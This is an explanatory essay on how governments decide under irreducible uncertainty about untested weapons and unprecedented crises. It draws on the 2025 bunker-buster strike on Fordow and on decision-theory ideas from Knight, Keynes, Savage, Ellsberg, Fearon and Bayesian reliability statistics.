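# Unprecedented strategic situations and untested capabilities as irreducible uncertainty

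## What counts as unprecedented or untested

Governments usually judge how a war or a strike will go by looking at earlier ones. Sometimes they have none to look at, because the weapon is new, two powers are facing each other for the first time, or a crisis has broken out between states that only recently acquired nuclear arms. Political scientists, economists and statisticians all study such decisions, but they use different terms. An *unprecedented situation* is one with no past case similar enough to supply an agreed estimate of its outcome. An *untested capability* is a weapon, force or system that nobody has used against a real opponent in war.

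In June 2025 the US president, Donald Trump, had to decide whether to rely on an untested capability. Israel was at war with Iran, and its bombs could not reach Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. The United States had a bomb for such targets, the 30,000-pound GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, which only the B-2 stealth bomber can carry. It had been tested several times but never used in battle. According to Axios' *Trump presses aides on whether bunker-buster plan to bomb Iran will work* (2025), Trump asked his military advisers whether it would destroy Fordow, and Pentagon officials told him they were confident that it would, but others in the department were not. Two defence officials quoted in The Irish Times' *Trump caution on US involvement linked to doubts about 'bunker buster' bomb* (2025) had been briefed that even several of the bombs would not reach deep enough,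 and would only collapse tunnels and bury the plant under rubble.

The disagreement arose despite extensive study. The assessments behind the sceptical briefing came from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon body that tested the bomb. After the strike, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited two DTRA officers with more than 15 years' work on this one target. He said the programme ran hundreds of test shots and at one stage used more supercomputer hours than anyone else in the country (DTRA, *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members*, 2025).

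### Four records that may be missing

Calling a weapon "untested" can refer to several different gaps. There may be no record of the weapon's physical performance, of the doctrine (the method of using it), of the opponent's response, or of its use against a particular kind of opponent. Any one of these records can be missing even when the others are well documented, and peacetime work fills some of the gaps much better than others.

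Physical performance is the easiest to study in advance. Since the 1960s, engineers have had equations for how far a projectile burrows, using only the weapon's nose shape, weight, diameter and speed, and the type of ground. Geoff Brumfiel, in NPR's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025), used one of these equations to estimate that the GBU-57 would penetrate about 80 metres of silty clay but only 7.9 metres of medium-strength rock. Fordow lies under nearly 90 metres of rock. There was therefore more doubt about the mountain's geology than about the bomb, and fractures and gaps in the rock can also deflect a bomb.

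Full-scale tests help, but they are usually few. The US National Academies have noted that budgets and schedules keep samples small in operational weapons testing. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, recorded two drops of a single Massive Ordnance Penetrator and one drop of three between December 2016 and May 2017, all on representative targets in New Mexico. Its entry for fiscal year 2024, *Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP) Modification*, adds that diverted funds and rising costs had cut the small-scale lethality tests for a new fuze by about half, and that the Air Force had not fully funded the final full-scale tests.

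A weapon may work even though nobody has tested the method of using it. Axios' *The U.S. could join Israel's war with Iran* (2025) repeated remarks by the military historian Robert Pape, who thought that destroying Fordow would probably take at least two bombs on exactly the same spot. He was sure the Air Force had the technical ability, but said nobody had done it in a real war. Caine said planners actually assigned six bombs to each of two ventilation shafts: one to knock off a concrete cap, four to fall down the open shaft at more than 1,000 feet per second, and a spare in case one of the others failed. No wartime rate existed for that kind of failure. Gaps in doctrine can also last for years after a weapon first flies. The American B-17 bomber first flew in 1935, but there were too few early aircraft to practise the "box" formations meant to let bombers defend themselves, and crews refined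 the method in combat.

The opponent's response is harder to rehearse, because the opponent is trying to make the weapon fail and takes no part in the tests. Iran covered the shafts with concrete only days before the attack, so the planners had to allow for it late, and they could not know what Iran would do afterwards. Axios' *It was a headfake* (2025) reports that during the strike Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, told Iran's foreign minister in a message that it was a one-off aimed only at the nuclear programme. The message looks like an attempt to influence a reaction that Washington could not predict. An opponent can also respond more slowly, by digging deeper. Raymond Jeanloz, who co-wrote a 2005 National Academies study of earth-penetrating weapons, told NPR that this costs less than building a bomb to reach the extra depth. Dawn reported that Senator Chris Murphy said after a post-strike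 classified briefing that some Iranian capabilities were already too far underground for American bombs. A weapon's good performance record can therefore become outdated once the opponent has seen the weapon perform.

The Americans had much more evidence about the kind of opponent they faced. They had dealt with the Islamic Republic since 1979, had tried and failed to rescue hostages there in 1980, and had just spent months in failed diplomacy with it. But the 2025 bombing was the most direct US military action against Iran in all that time, so the evidence came from milder clashes. Two states in their first nuclear crisis have less evidence of this kind, and two societies in first contact have none. Such situations are unprecedented even when the weapons are familiar.

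The economist Frank Knight, whose 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* is the usual starting point on this subject, held that all prediction works by analogy. He observed that people assume things alike in some respects will behave alike in others, and that they regroup things to suit the problem at hand. A planner who groups Fordow with the tunnels on the test range has a record to work from, while one who classes it by depth and geology has very little. Both groupings are reasonable, so planners can disagree about which past cases are similar enough to use. That is why the definition of an unprecedented situation depends on whether past cases supply an *agreed* estimate.

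### Risk, uncertainty and priors

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word *risk* for cases in which the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with insurance. He used *uncertainty* for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, meaning that no well-founded probability is available. The political scientist Katzenstein (2025), in *“An Imaginary Knowledge of the Perfect Truth” Meets the Risk-Uncertainty Conundrum*, extends *uncertainty* to cases where even the possible events are unknown, such as the effects of technologies not yet invented. He also thinks that scholars of world politics habitually treat uncertainty as risk, and that this is why events such as the fall of the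 Berlin Wall keep surprising them.

Knight conceded that someone facing a single decision will express a personal estimate as a probability and act on it. He added that the person's confidence is largely independent of how good the judgement is. A US official told Axios that before the Fordow strike the military told Trump they were "sure it was going to work". That sounds like a probability close to one, but there was no group of past strikes on deep mountain plants from which to calculate it.

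A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it sees the relevant evidence. Priors matter a great deal when there is no track record, as an invented example shows. Suppose one official starts out as if she had seen a weapon succeed in 9 of 10 uses, and a colleague as if he had seen it succeed in 4 of 10. They then watch 100 real uses, of which 80 succeed. Combined with their starting points, this gives her 89 successes in 110, or 81 per cent, and him 84 in 110, or 76 per cent, so for most purposes they now agree. Without any real uses to watch, they would remain at 90 and 40 per cent. Scholars dispute whether either official can justify any probability for a first-ever event, but in practice people do start from one.

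*Irreducible uncertainty* has several meanings. Here it means uncertainty that analysis cannot remove before the event, though the event itself may remove it. Engineers have long treated irreducibility as relative in a similar way. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty irreducible when the modeller does not foresee any possibility of reducing it. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) points out that, on this view, the same uncertainty can change category when someone finds a new question to ask.

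Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the point with a very small example. In a military version of it, a hidden coin has already landed and determines what will happen at the target. All the data come from a test range, where results are fair coin tosses independent of the hidden coin. A million results from the range leave the uncertainty about the target at its original one bit, the uncertainty of a single fair toss, while one observation at the target would remove it entirely.

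Real tests are seldom as useless as that. In a noisier version of the example, Young lets a small share of the data come from the target itself. The uncertainty then shrinks, but the number of observations needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one observation in a hundred comes from the target, it takes roughly a hundred observations to learn much. Analysts can learn a fair amount about how a bomb behaves in rock by dropping it on a realistic tunnel, but they learn next to nothing about what Iran will do the following week. Uncertainty about an opponent's response is therefore usually harder to reduce.

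The event itself may remove only part of the uncertainty. The strike on Fordow showed that the bombs worked. By Caine's account, all 14 dropped in the operation, 12 of them at Fordow, guided accurately and functioned as intended; DOT&E repeated this in its next annual entry and took the programme off its oversight list. The damage inside the mountain was much less clear. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reported that Trump claimed obliteration, while early intelligence assessments and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested a setback of only months. By November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described the enrichment plants hit in the campaign as destroyed or badly damaged. Yet Iran had still not let inspectors back into any bombed site, and the agency did not know the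 exact location of a further enrichment plant at Isfahan. The larger dispute also remained unresolved. In May 2026 Trump was seriously considering new strikes, according to Axios' *Trump met top advisers on Iran as he weighs return to war* (2026).

### The bargaining range

Whether a missing record leads to war depends on how it affects bargaining. War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee its result would do better to agree on that result without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon built the standard model on this observation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which treats war as a costly lottery. States A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, B wins it with probability 1 − *p*, and each bears a cost, *c*A or *c*B, whoever wins. War is then worth 100*p* − *c*A to A and 100(1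 − *p*) − *c*B to B.

Suppose war costs each side 10 and both believe that each wins half the time. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to either side. A will accept any settlement that gives it more than 40. B also wants more than 40, so it will accept any settlement that gives A less than 60. Every split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better for both than war, and these splits make up the *bargaining range*. In general, the range runs from 100*p* − *c*A to 100*p* + *c*B, and its width is the sum of the two costs, here 20. Fearon uses a cost of $20 each out of $100 in his example, which widens the range to $31 through $69.

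The bargaining range stays open even when one side is much stronger. If both sides come to believe that a new weapon gives A an 80 per cent chance of winning, the range moves to between 70 and 90 and stays just as wide. B gets a worse deal than before, but still a better one than it would get by fighting. The risk involved in war does not close the range either. Fearon assumes that states are risk-neutral or risk-averse. If they are risk-averse, the range is wider, and some settlement beats war even when fighting costs nothing. He also assumes that the prize can be divided, arguing that states can usually add side-payments or link one issue to another.

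So nobody needs to know who would win, but both sides do need to accept the same value of *p*, or at least values that are close. One obvious source for these estimates is past wars or earlier uses of the same weapon. An untested capability has no such history, and if the two sides' estimates differ enough, the range can disappear.

That is a reason to expect more war where no record exists. There is also reason to expect less, because a leader who cannot tell whether a weapon will work may prefer not to use it. Trump held back in the days before he ordered the strike partly because of his doubts about the bomb. Does missing data make war more likely overall? And do capable agents, whether governments, commanders or AI systems, respond to it with caution or with *extrapolation*, applying a pattern learned in known cases to one outside their range? The evidence comes from formal models, statistics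 and archives on past crises and first encounters, peacetime tests and wartime use, and experiments in which AI models play states or make forecasts. No one kind is enough, since a formal model's result depends on its assumptions, the historical record holds only past cases, and tests and simulations leave out the real opponent.

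## Whether a probability can be given to a first-ever event

A government can ask how likely a weapon is to work even if it has never seen the weapon used. Economists and philosophers have disagreed for about a century about whether the answer can be a number and what a sensible person should do if it cannot.

### Knight and Keynes

Knight thought that people still produce numbers under uncertainty. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has too few similar cases to tabulate, so he makes an estimate and then estimates how far to trust it. Knight reluctantly used the word "probability" for such judgements too, but he thought it meaningless to speak of an objective probability that one is correct.

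Knight did not claim that the boundary between risk and uncertainty was sharp. Even when no past events are similar enough to count, one can count how often an adviser has been right. If a general has usually been right, that is some reason to believe him about a weapon nobody has used. Knight thought people judge reliability this way constantly, though within a more or less defined field of prediction. A good record in conventional air campaigns may therefore be weak evidence of a general's judgement in a first nuclear crisis.

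The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, put the prospect of a European war in the same class as the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He argued that there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability for any of them: "We simply do not know." He added that people who have to act do their best to overlook this and behave as if they had done the calculation. An article published by the IMF (2026) restates his view that investors in financial markets fall back on conventional wisdom, which rests on so little that it breaks down from time to time.

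In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the evidence bearing on it. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Suppose officials give two weapons a 60 per cent chance of success, one based on a hundred uses in war and the other on a computer model. The first estimate has much more weight. Much of the later dispute is about whether that difference should affect decisions.

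### Probabilities from bets

Keynes believed that probability was an objective relation between propositions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*. Ramsey criticised this idea in a review, and his own theory did without such relations, which he thought nobody could perceive. In *Truth and probability*, Ramsey (1931) measured a person's degree of belief by the bets she would accept. This method can give a probability to any event, including one that has never happened, because one can always ask at what odds she would bet on it.

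Ramsey also argued that these degrees of belief should obey the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose an official would pay 60 for a ticket that returns 100 if a new weapon works, and also 60 for a ticket that returns 100 if it fails. A bookmaker sells her both, so she pays 120 and collects 100 whatever happens. If her two prices add up to only 80, the bookmaker buys both tickets from her instead, and she takes in 80 and pays out 100. She avoids a sure loss only if the prices add up to exactly 100. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call beliefs that allow no Dutch book *coherent*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a thoroughly subjective theory of probability on coherence in 1937.

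The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He asked what would make a person's choices between actions consistent. *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling*, by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, illustrates his main axioms with bets on a horse race that have trips as prizes. One axiom requires that a person can rank any two gambles, and that the rankings do not run in a circle. Two more keep tastes separate from beliefs. The last is the *sure-thing principle*, which requires that if two gambles give the same result in some case, that result should not affect the choice between them. Suppose both gambles give a trip to Philadelphia if Horse A loses, but if it wins, one gives a trip to Paris and the other a trip to London. Replacing Philadelphia with Montreal in both gambles should not change anyone's choice.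 Savage proved that anyone who follows these axioms, plus some technical ones, chooses as if she gave every event a single probability and picked the action with the highest expected utility. People who reason this way are called Bayesians, because they revise their probabilities by Bayes's rule when evidence arrives.

Coherence is a weak test, however. The two officials who started from 90 and 40 per cent in the earlier example are both coherent, and without any uses of the weapon to observe, they will continue to disagree. Gilboa and colleagues' *Rationality of Belief* (2004) gives the more extreme case of a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates correctly by Bayes's rule and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise his ideas. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms, as may a commander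 who is certain that a weapon works and blames the crew for every failed test.

The betting argument also assumes that a person must be ready to take one side or the other of any bet. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by such a rule. Governments are less free to abstain than bettors, since declining to attack is also a choice with consequences. But a single choice between fighting and settling shows at most whether a government's probability lies above or below some threshold.

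### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described an experiment in which reasonable people seem to have no single probability. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and a bet on its color pays as follows.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Blue (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
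| Blue | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Not red | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Not blue | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than blue, but the second implies that "blue or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", and so that blue is more likely than red.

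They break an axiom called the sure-thing principle. The bets on red and blue both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If both paid 100 on yellow instead, the bet on red would become a bet on "not blue", and the bet on blue would become a bet on "not red". Since the change is the same for both bets, someone who preferred red to blue should also prefer "not blue" to "not red".

The popular bets all have known odds. Red wins one time in three and "not red" two times in three. The chance for blue could be anything from zero to two thirds, and for "not blue" anything from one third to one. Economists call the preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*. Gilboa and colleagues compare a coin that many tosses have shown to be fair with a coin nobody knows anything about. A Bayesian who sees no reason to favour either side gives heads a probability of one half in both cases, so has no reason to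 prefer betting on the tested coin. Savage's theory represents probability but not what Keynes called weight.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that does fit the popular choices. The decision-maker keeps a whole set *C* of probability distributions that she takes seriously. She values an action *f* at its worst expected utility over that set:

V(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E*P*[*u*(*f*)]

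She then picks the action with the highest V. This is the *maxmin rule*. For the urn, *C* contains every distribution that gives red exactly one third. The bet on red is worth 33 and the bet on blue 0, while "not red" is worth 67 and "not blue" 33. The rule therefore selects red and "not red", the bets that most people prefer. If *C* has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

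### Small worlds and missing possibilities

Binmore points out that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his own theory outside what he termed a small world. In a small world, a person can imagine every piece of information that might reach her, ask what she would then believe, and adjust her answers until they are consistent. Savage revised his own answers to a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais after someone in Paris showed him that they were inconsistent. On Binmore's reading, the axioms describe the end of this process and don't help a person when there are too many possible futures to go through. The first war between two nuclear states, unlike a card game, does not look like a small world.

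Many economists answer Savage's worry by making the list of possible states detailed enough to cover everything that could matter. Gilboa and colleagues also argue that this leaves nothing to base a prior on. Any information that might help in choosing the prior is already part of the description of the states, and the prior has to come before all of that information.

Decisions about war also differ from the urn, where anyone can check afterwards whether the ball was yellow. A full description of each possible state in a crisis has to say what would happen if the president attacked and what would happen if the president did not, and only one of these will ever be observed. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, use this case to argue that the axioms are much less compelling when the analyst has had to construct the states. The sure-thing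 principle then requires decision-makers to compare imaginary actions across events that nobody can ever verify.

Sometimes a planner's list of possibilities omits the decisive one. Economists call this *unawareness*, which differs from thinking something unlikely because the person has not thought of it. Suppose a planner gives a strike a 70 per cent chance of destroying a bunker and a 30 per cent chance of failing, and it does not occur to her that the opponent may have emptied the bunker the week before. Her probabilities add up to one, and nobody can make a Dutch book against her with bets on the outcomes she has listed. Updating by Bayes's rule will not reveal the missing possibility, since it only redistributes probability among those already on the list. She could add an entry for "something else", but she would have no idea what payoff to assign it.

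Binmore cites the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as such a surprise, and says that more computing power would not have solved the problem. Nobody blames Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. Binmore argues that after an unforeseen event, it can be reasonable to think everything through again, even if the result differs from what Bayes's rule would have given. Maxmin handles unawareness no better, because it guards only against the worst case that someone has thought of.

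Unawareness and ambiguity may be closely related. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, cite results by Gilboa and Schmeidler and by Sujoy Mukerji showing that one kind of ambiguous belief is equivalent to ordinary probability over a longer list of states, including some the decision-maker has left out. A vague sense that the odds are unreliable may therefore be the only sign that the decision-maker's list is incomplete.

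### Arbitrary priors and inconsistent plans

Even with a complete list, there may be no good reason for choosing one prior over another. Gilboa and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", two words they made up, and to give the probability that all cydophines are abordites. One half may seem neutral, but the answer is one quarter if four possibilities are equally likely: all cydophines are abordites, cydophines are a wider class than abordites, the two overlap in part, or they don't overlap. No number is illogical, but they call it irrational to pick one arbitrarily and then insist that it is the probability.

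They apply the argument to a US administration deciding whether to go to war with a country that it suspects of making nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about how likely the country is to have a working weapon within a year. If a 90 per cent probability would justify war and 20 per cent would not, an administration that chooses 90 just to have a number goes to war for no defensible reason. The same economists note in their paper on economic modelling that searching the historical record does not solve the problem. It would be unreasonable to count every past conflict, and no past conflict is identical to this one.

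Their alternatives are to keep a default, here peace, unless there is good reason to leave it, or to plan for the worst case (maxmin). They admit that a default protects whatever happens to be the status quo, and that maxmin violates the sure-thing principle. But they hold that some situations have no perfectly rational choice, and that violating an axiom can be less irrational than making up a prior and taking it seriously.

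Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that people who accept the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn will be embarrassed once they see where those choices lead when information arrives in stages. Their examples use a slightly different urn, but the argument is the same with Ellsberg's colours. Suppose someone who follows maxmin intends to bet on "not red", which is worth 67. Before the bet becomes final, she learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, it must be red or blue. She updates each distribution in her set by Bayes's rule and finds that the chance of red lies between one third and one, and the chance of blue between zero and two thirds. Red now has the better worst case, so she switches to it. If the ball is yellow, she wins anyway. Her plan is therefore a bet on red or yellow, which is the "not blue" bet that she rejected at the start.

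Her change of mind can cost her money. If she paid a small fee to choose late, she ends up with "not blue" minus the fee, which is worse than having "not blue" for free, whatever colour comes up. If she sees the switch coming, she will prefer not to hear about the yellow balls. By the maxmin arithmetic, she would give up as much as 33 of the 100, the difference between the two bets, to stay ignorant. The equivalent in a crisis would be a government turning down free reconnaissance because the report would make it abandon a plan it now prefers.

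She could instead bind herself to her original plan, but then her choice can depend on money she has already spent, which economics students are taught to ignore. Suppose she can pay a fee of 30 to win 100 if the ball is yellow, and must choose between red and blue if it is not. Under maxmin, she pays and then bets on blue, a plan worth 67 − 30 = 37, compared with 33 for not paying and betting on red. If the fee were 40, she would not pay, and she would bet on red. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, she faces the same choice between red and blue in both cases, yet she bets on blue if she has paid the fee and on red if she has not.

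The ambiguity theorist Marciano Siniscalchi accepts these results but does not find most of them embarrassing. His *Two out of three ain't bad* argues that a theorist can have any two of three things: complete freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, decisions that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that people always carry out. On his account, a person who refuses information still values it, but she gives it up because ignorance commits her to the plan she likes best today. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected this defence. They argue that someone who throws away cigarettes is dealing with a physical craving, whereas someone who dislikes the decisions she will make using her own model of the world can change the model.

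Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, looks for a position between them. He agrees that a mere distaste for ambiguity justifies nothing, but thinks an arbitrary prior does harm. He shows this with a version of Pascal's wager in which more than twenty rival gods each demand exclusive loyalty, with equal evidence for each. With his payoffs, choosing one faith makes sense only for someone who gives that god a probability of at least 5 per cent. The believer cannot give 5 per cent to all of them, since the total would exceed 100, and has no reason to favour one. Nehring would keep the whole set of reasonable priors and look for a choice that holds up across them.

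The two criticisms apply at different points. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that Bayesian method does not specify what makes a belief reasonable or how to form one, a gap that a first-ever event exposes. Their own objections concern plans carried out in stages, so they matter little for a single irrevocable order but a good deal for a crisis in which intelligence arrives every day.

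Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people make the popular choices because they have learned to be wary of bets with unknown odds, which in ordinary life the person offering the bet may have rigged. They argue that this wariness is sound when an opponent can change the odds and a mistake when nobody can. The rock above Fordow could not react to American planning, but Iran could, and it covered the ventilation shafts with concrete. When an opponent wants a weapon to fail and can affect whether it does, planners have good reason to expect results near the bottom of their range.

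### Settling, fighting and waiting

In this invented example, the choice depends on the decision rule. A government can settle a dispute and receive 50, or fight and receive 90 if its untested weapon works and 10 if it does not. Its advisers agree only that the probability *p* of the weapon working is between 0.2 and 0.9. The expected value of fighting is 10 + 80*p*, which ranges from 26 to 82 and equals the 50 from settling when *p* is 0.5.

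A Bayesian who spreads her belief evenly over the interval has an average *p* of 0.55. Fighting is then worth 54, so she fights. Another Bayesian might give "works" and "fails" equal chances, which makes fighting worth 50 and leaves him indifferent. Both can say they have favoured no possibility over another.

Maxmin uses the bottom of the range. Fighting is worth 26 there, so the government settles.

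Under *minimax regret*, which Savage discussed in 1951, a government compares each option with the best one available and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Settling falls short by 82 − 50 = 32 if *p* is 0.9, and fighting falls short by 50 − 26 = 24 if *p* is 0.2, so a government following this rule would fight.

That result is fragile. If the government measures regret against what actually happens to the weapon instead of against each possible value of *p*, both options have a largest regret of 40 and the rule does not favor either. Adding an option can also reverse the answer. Suppose a third plan is worth 90 if the weapon fails and 10 if it works, so its expected value is 74 when *p* is 0.2 and 18 when *p* is 0.9. The largest regret from fighting rises to 74 − 26 = 48, while that from settling stays at 32. The third plan has a largest regret of 64, so the government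 would not choose it, but adding it changes the decision from fighting to settling. Nehring defends this kind of dependence on the available options as a proper part of robust choice, though many economists regard it as a defect.

Now suppose the opponent is the one building an untested weapon. The government can strike at once with familiar forces and get 40 for certain. If it waits, it gets 90 if the opponent's weapon never works and 10 if it does. The chance that the weapon never works lies between 0.2 and 0.9, so the expected value of waiting lies between 26 and 82, the same range that fighting had before.

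| Rule | Settle for 50, or fight with an untested weapon | Strike for a sure 40, or wait |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the interval | Fight (54 against 50) | Wait (54 against 40) |
| Maxmin | Settle (50 against 26) | Strike (40 against 26) |
| Minimax regret | Fight (largest regret 24 against 32) | Wait (largest regret 14 against 42) |

Maxmin led to peace in the first case, but it is the only one of the three rules that leads to an attack in the second. The default of peace that Gilboa and colleagues describe would avoid war in both. They present this default and worst-case planning as two cautious answers to the same question about a suspected nuclear programme, but the two can lead to opposite choices when the worst case follows from waiting. Caution about probabilities steers a government away from whichever option has the less certain odds, so it can lead to war in crises where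 peace is that option.

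## Why a richer model does not replace missing observations

In the last example, every decision rule started from a range of 0.2 to 0.9 for the chance that the weapon works. A government will want to narrow that range, and may commission a more detailed model. The programme behind the Fordow strike used a huge amount of supercomputer time. How far a model can narrow the range depends on what its builders already know.

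### What a simulation returns

Suppose an analyst simulates a bomb and assumes that its hit rate is 80 per cent. In each run the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and records a hit if the number is below 0.8. After a million runs, the share of hits will almost certainly lie between 79.8 and 80.2 per cent. If she had assumed 50 per cent, the share would lie just as close to 50. The runs contain no evidence about the real hit rate, because no real bomb affected them.

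Philosophers have disagreed about whether such *Monte Carlo* simulations, which use random draws, count as experiments. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, argue that they do not, because an experiment involves contact with the thing under study, while a simulation only works out the consequences of what its builders put in. The random draws are not discoveries, since a formula that generates random-looking numbers works as well as a coin or a Geiger counter. In one of their examples, 100 draws gave an estimate of 0.816 for π/4, and 10,000 draws gave 0.785, closer to the true value, 0.7854, which the mathematics had already fixed.

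Working out consequences can still be useful. The Fordow plan assigned six bombs to each ventilation shaft, including one spare, so five had to work. If each bomb works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least five work is 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶. That is 66 per cent when *p* is 0.8, 89 per cent when it is 0.9 and 97 per cent when it is 0.95. Raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the chance of failure from about one in three to one in thirty. Planners can see from the calculation how much depends on *p*, and so that they need to measure it, but they cannot get its value from the calculation.

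A model can also hide the uncertainty in its inputs. A consultant's page, Statistical Engineering's *Monte Carlo Oversights*, warns that most engineering simulations treat estimated values as if they were known, and so can grossly understate the probability of rare events. Suppose the best estimate of *p*, the probability that a bomb works, is 0.9. Treating that estimate as exact gives a one-in-a-million chance that all six bombs fail. But if *p* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, the average is still 0.9, and the chance rises to 32 in a million.

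Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, point out that adding detail to a model sometimes makes it less accurate, and that in chaotic systems a small error in a model's structure can grow into a large error in its forecasts. They distinguish "weather-like" tasks, where forecasters can compare many predictions with what happened, from "climate-like" tasks, where they cannot do so in time. In climate-like tasks, confidence has to come from expert judgement about the model. For example, climate models produced a range meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the global temperature in 2100, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's experts put the chance at only about two-thirds. Forecasting the outcome of a weapon's first use is also a climate-like task, even if a computer has simulated that use many times.

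### How real trials change a prior

Real trials do supply evidence about *p*. The two officials who started from 90 and 40 per cent updated their priors by counting the successes and failures in such trials. The *Beta distribution* is the standard way to describe priors of this kind. Someone whose prior is Beta(*a*, *b*) expects a success rate of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and after *s* successes and *f* failures her updated belief is Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*). Beta(1, 1) spreads belief evenly over all possible rates, while Beta(1, 9) is pessimistic, with an expected success rate of 10 per cent.

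| Evidence | Expected rate from Beta(1, 1) | Expected rate from Beta(1, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 7 successes in 10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 70 successes in 100 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

With no trials, the two priors in the table differ by 40 percentage points, and philosophers dispute whether anyone is entitled to assign a probability at that stage. After ten trials the gap is still 27 points, so the choice of prior could easily determine whether to settle or fight. After a hundred trials the gap is 5 points.

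The sum *a* + *b* measures how firmly someone holds a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior. Beta(50, 50) and Beta(1, 1) both have an average of 0.5, but 7 successes in 10 trials raise the average of Beta(50, 50) only to 0.52. Keynes's weight of evidence therefore has a place in Bayesian statistics, because it determines how far new results change a person's mind. It does not affect a single bet placed before any results arrive.

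Counting simulated runs as trials would be a serious mistake. A million runs at an assumed success rate of 0.9 would turn an analyst's Beta(1, 1) prior into roughly Beta(900,000, 100,000). If the weapon then failed in seven of its first ten real uses, her estimate would still be 0.90. Statisticians make a milder version of this mistake when they fill gaps in a survey with *imputed* values, artificial entries drawn from an assumed distribution. The econometrician Charles Manski criticises the practice in *Inference with Imputed Data: The Allure of Making Stuff Up* (2022). He argues that no assumption can solve the problem of missing data in general, because an assumption's credibility varies between settings.

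### Ten flawless tests

Weapons programmes often have a short run of tests in which nothing went wrong. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* flawless tests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave open at 95 per cent confidence:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After ten flawless tests, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 26 per cent. A weapon that fails one time in four would still pass all ten tests about one time in eighteen. Surgeons face the same problem with new operations, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that they estimate the bound as roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, a shortcut the statistician James Hanley described in 1983. The shortcut is a little too high for ten tests, but for a hundred both methods give about 3 per cent.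 Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes 299 flawless tests. If the 14 bombs that worked in the 2025 strike are treated as independent trials, the bound is still 19 per cent.

The bound is not a best estimate, which would depend on the prior. After ten flawless tests, someone who began with Beta(1, 1) expects a failure rate of 8 per cent, while someone who began with Beta(1, 9) still expects 45 per cent. Even priors meant to express ignorance can disagree. Beta(½, ½), another common choice, gives 4.5 per cent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, conclude that analysts should use all the information they have and be "candid" rather than "conservative". Using the upper bound for safety can distort further calculations. If a strike needs three parts to work and each has passed ten tests, entering 26 per cent as each part's failure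 rate gives the strike a 41 per cent chance of success, although no part has ever failed.

### Bounds in place of a single number

These calculations all assume that the tests and the real event share one success rate. More tests cannot justify that assumption, as Young's example of the hidden coin showed. Econometricians call this an *identification problem*, one that remains even with unlimited data of the same kind. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes an approach to such problems called *partial identification*. The analyst first works out what the data show with no assumption about the missing cases, then adds assumptions to see how far each one narrows the answer.

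The starting point is an identity:

P(works) = P(works | observed) × P(observed) + P(works | unobserved) × P(unobserved)

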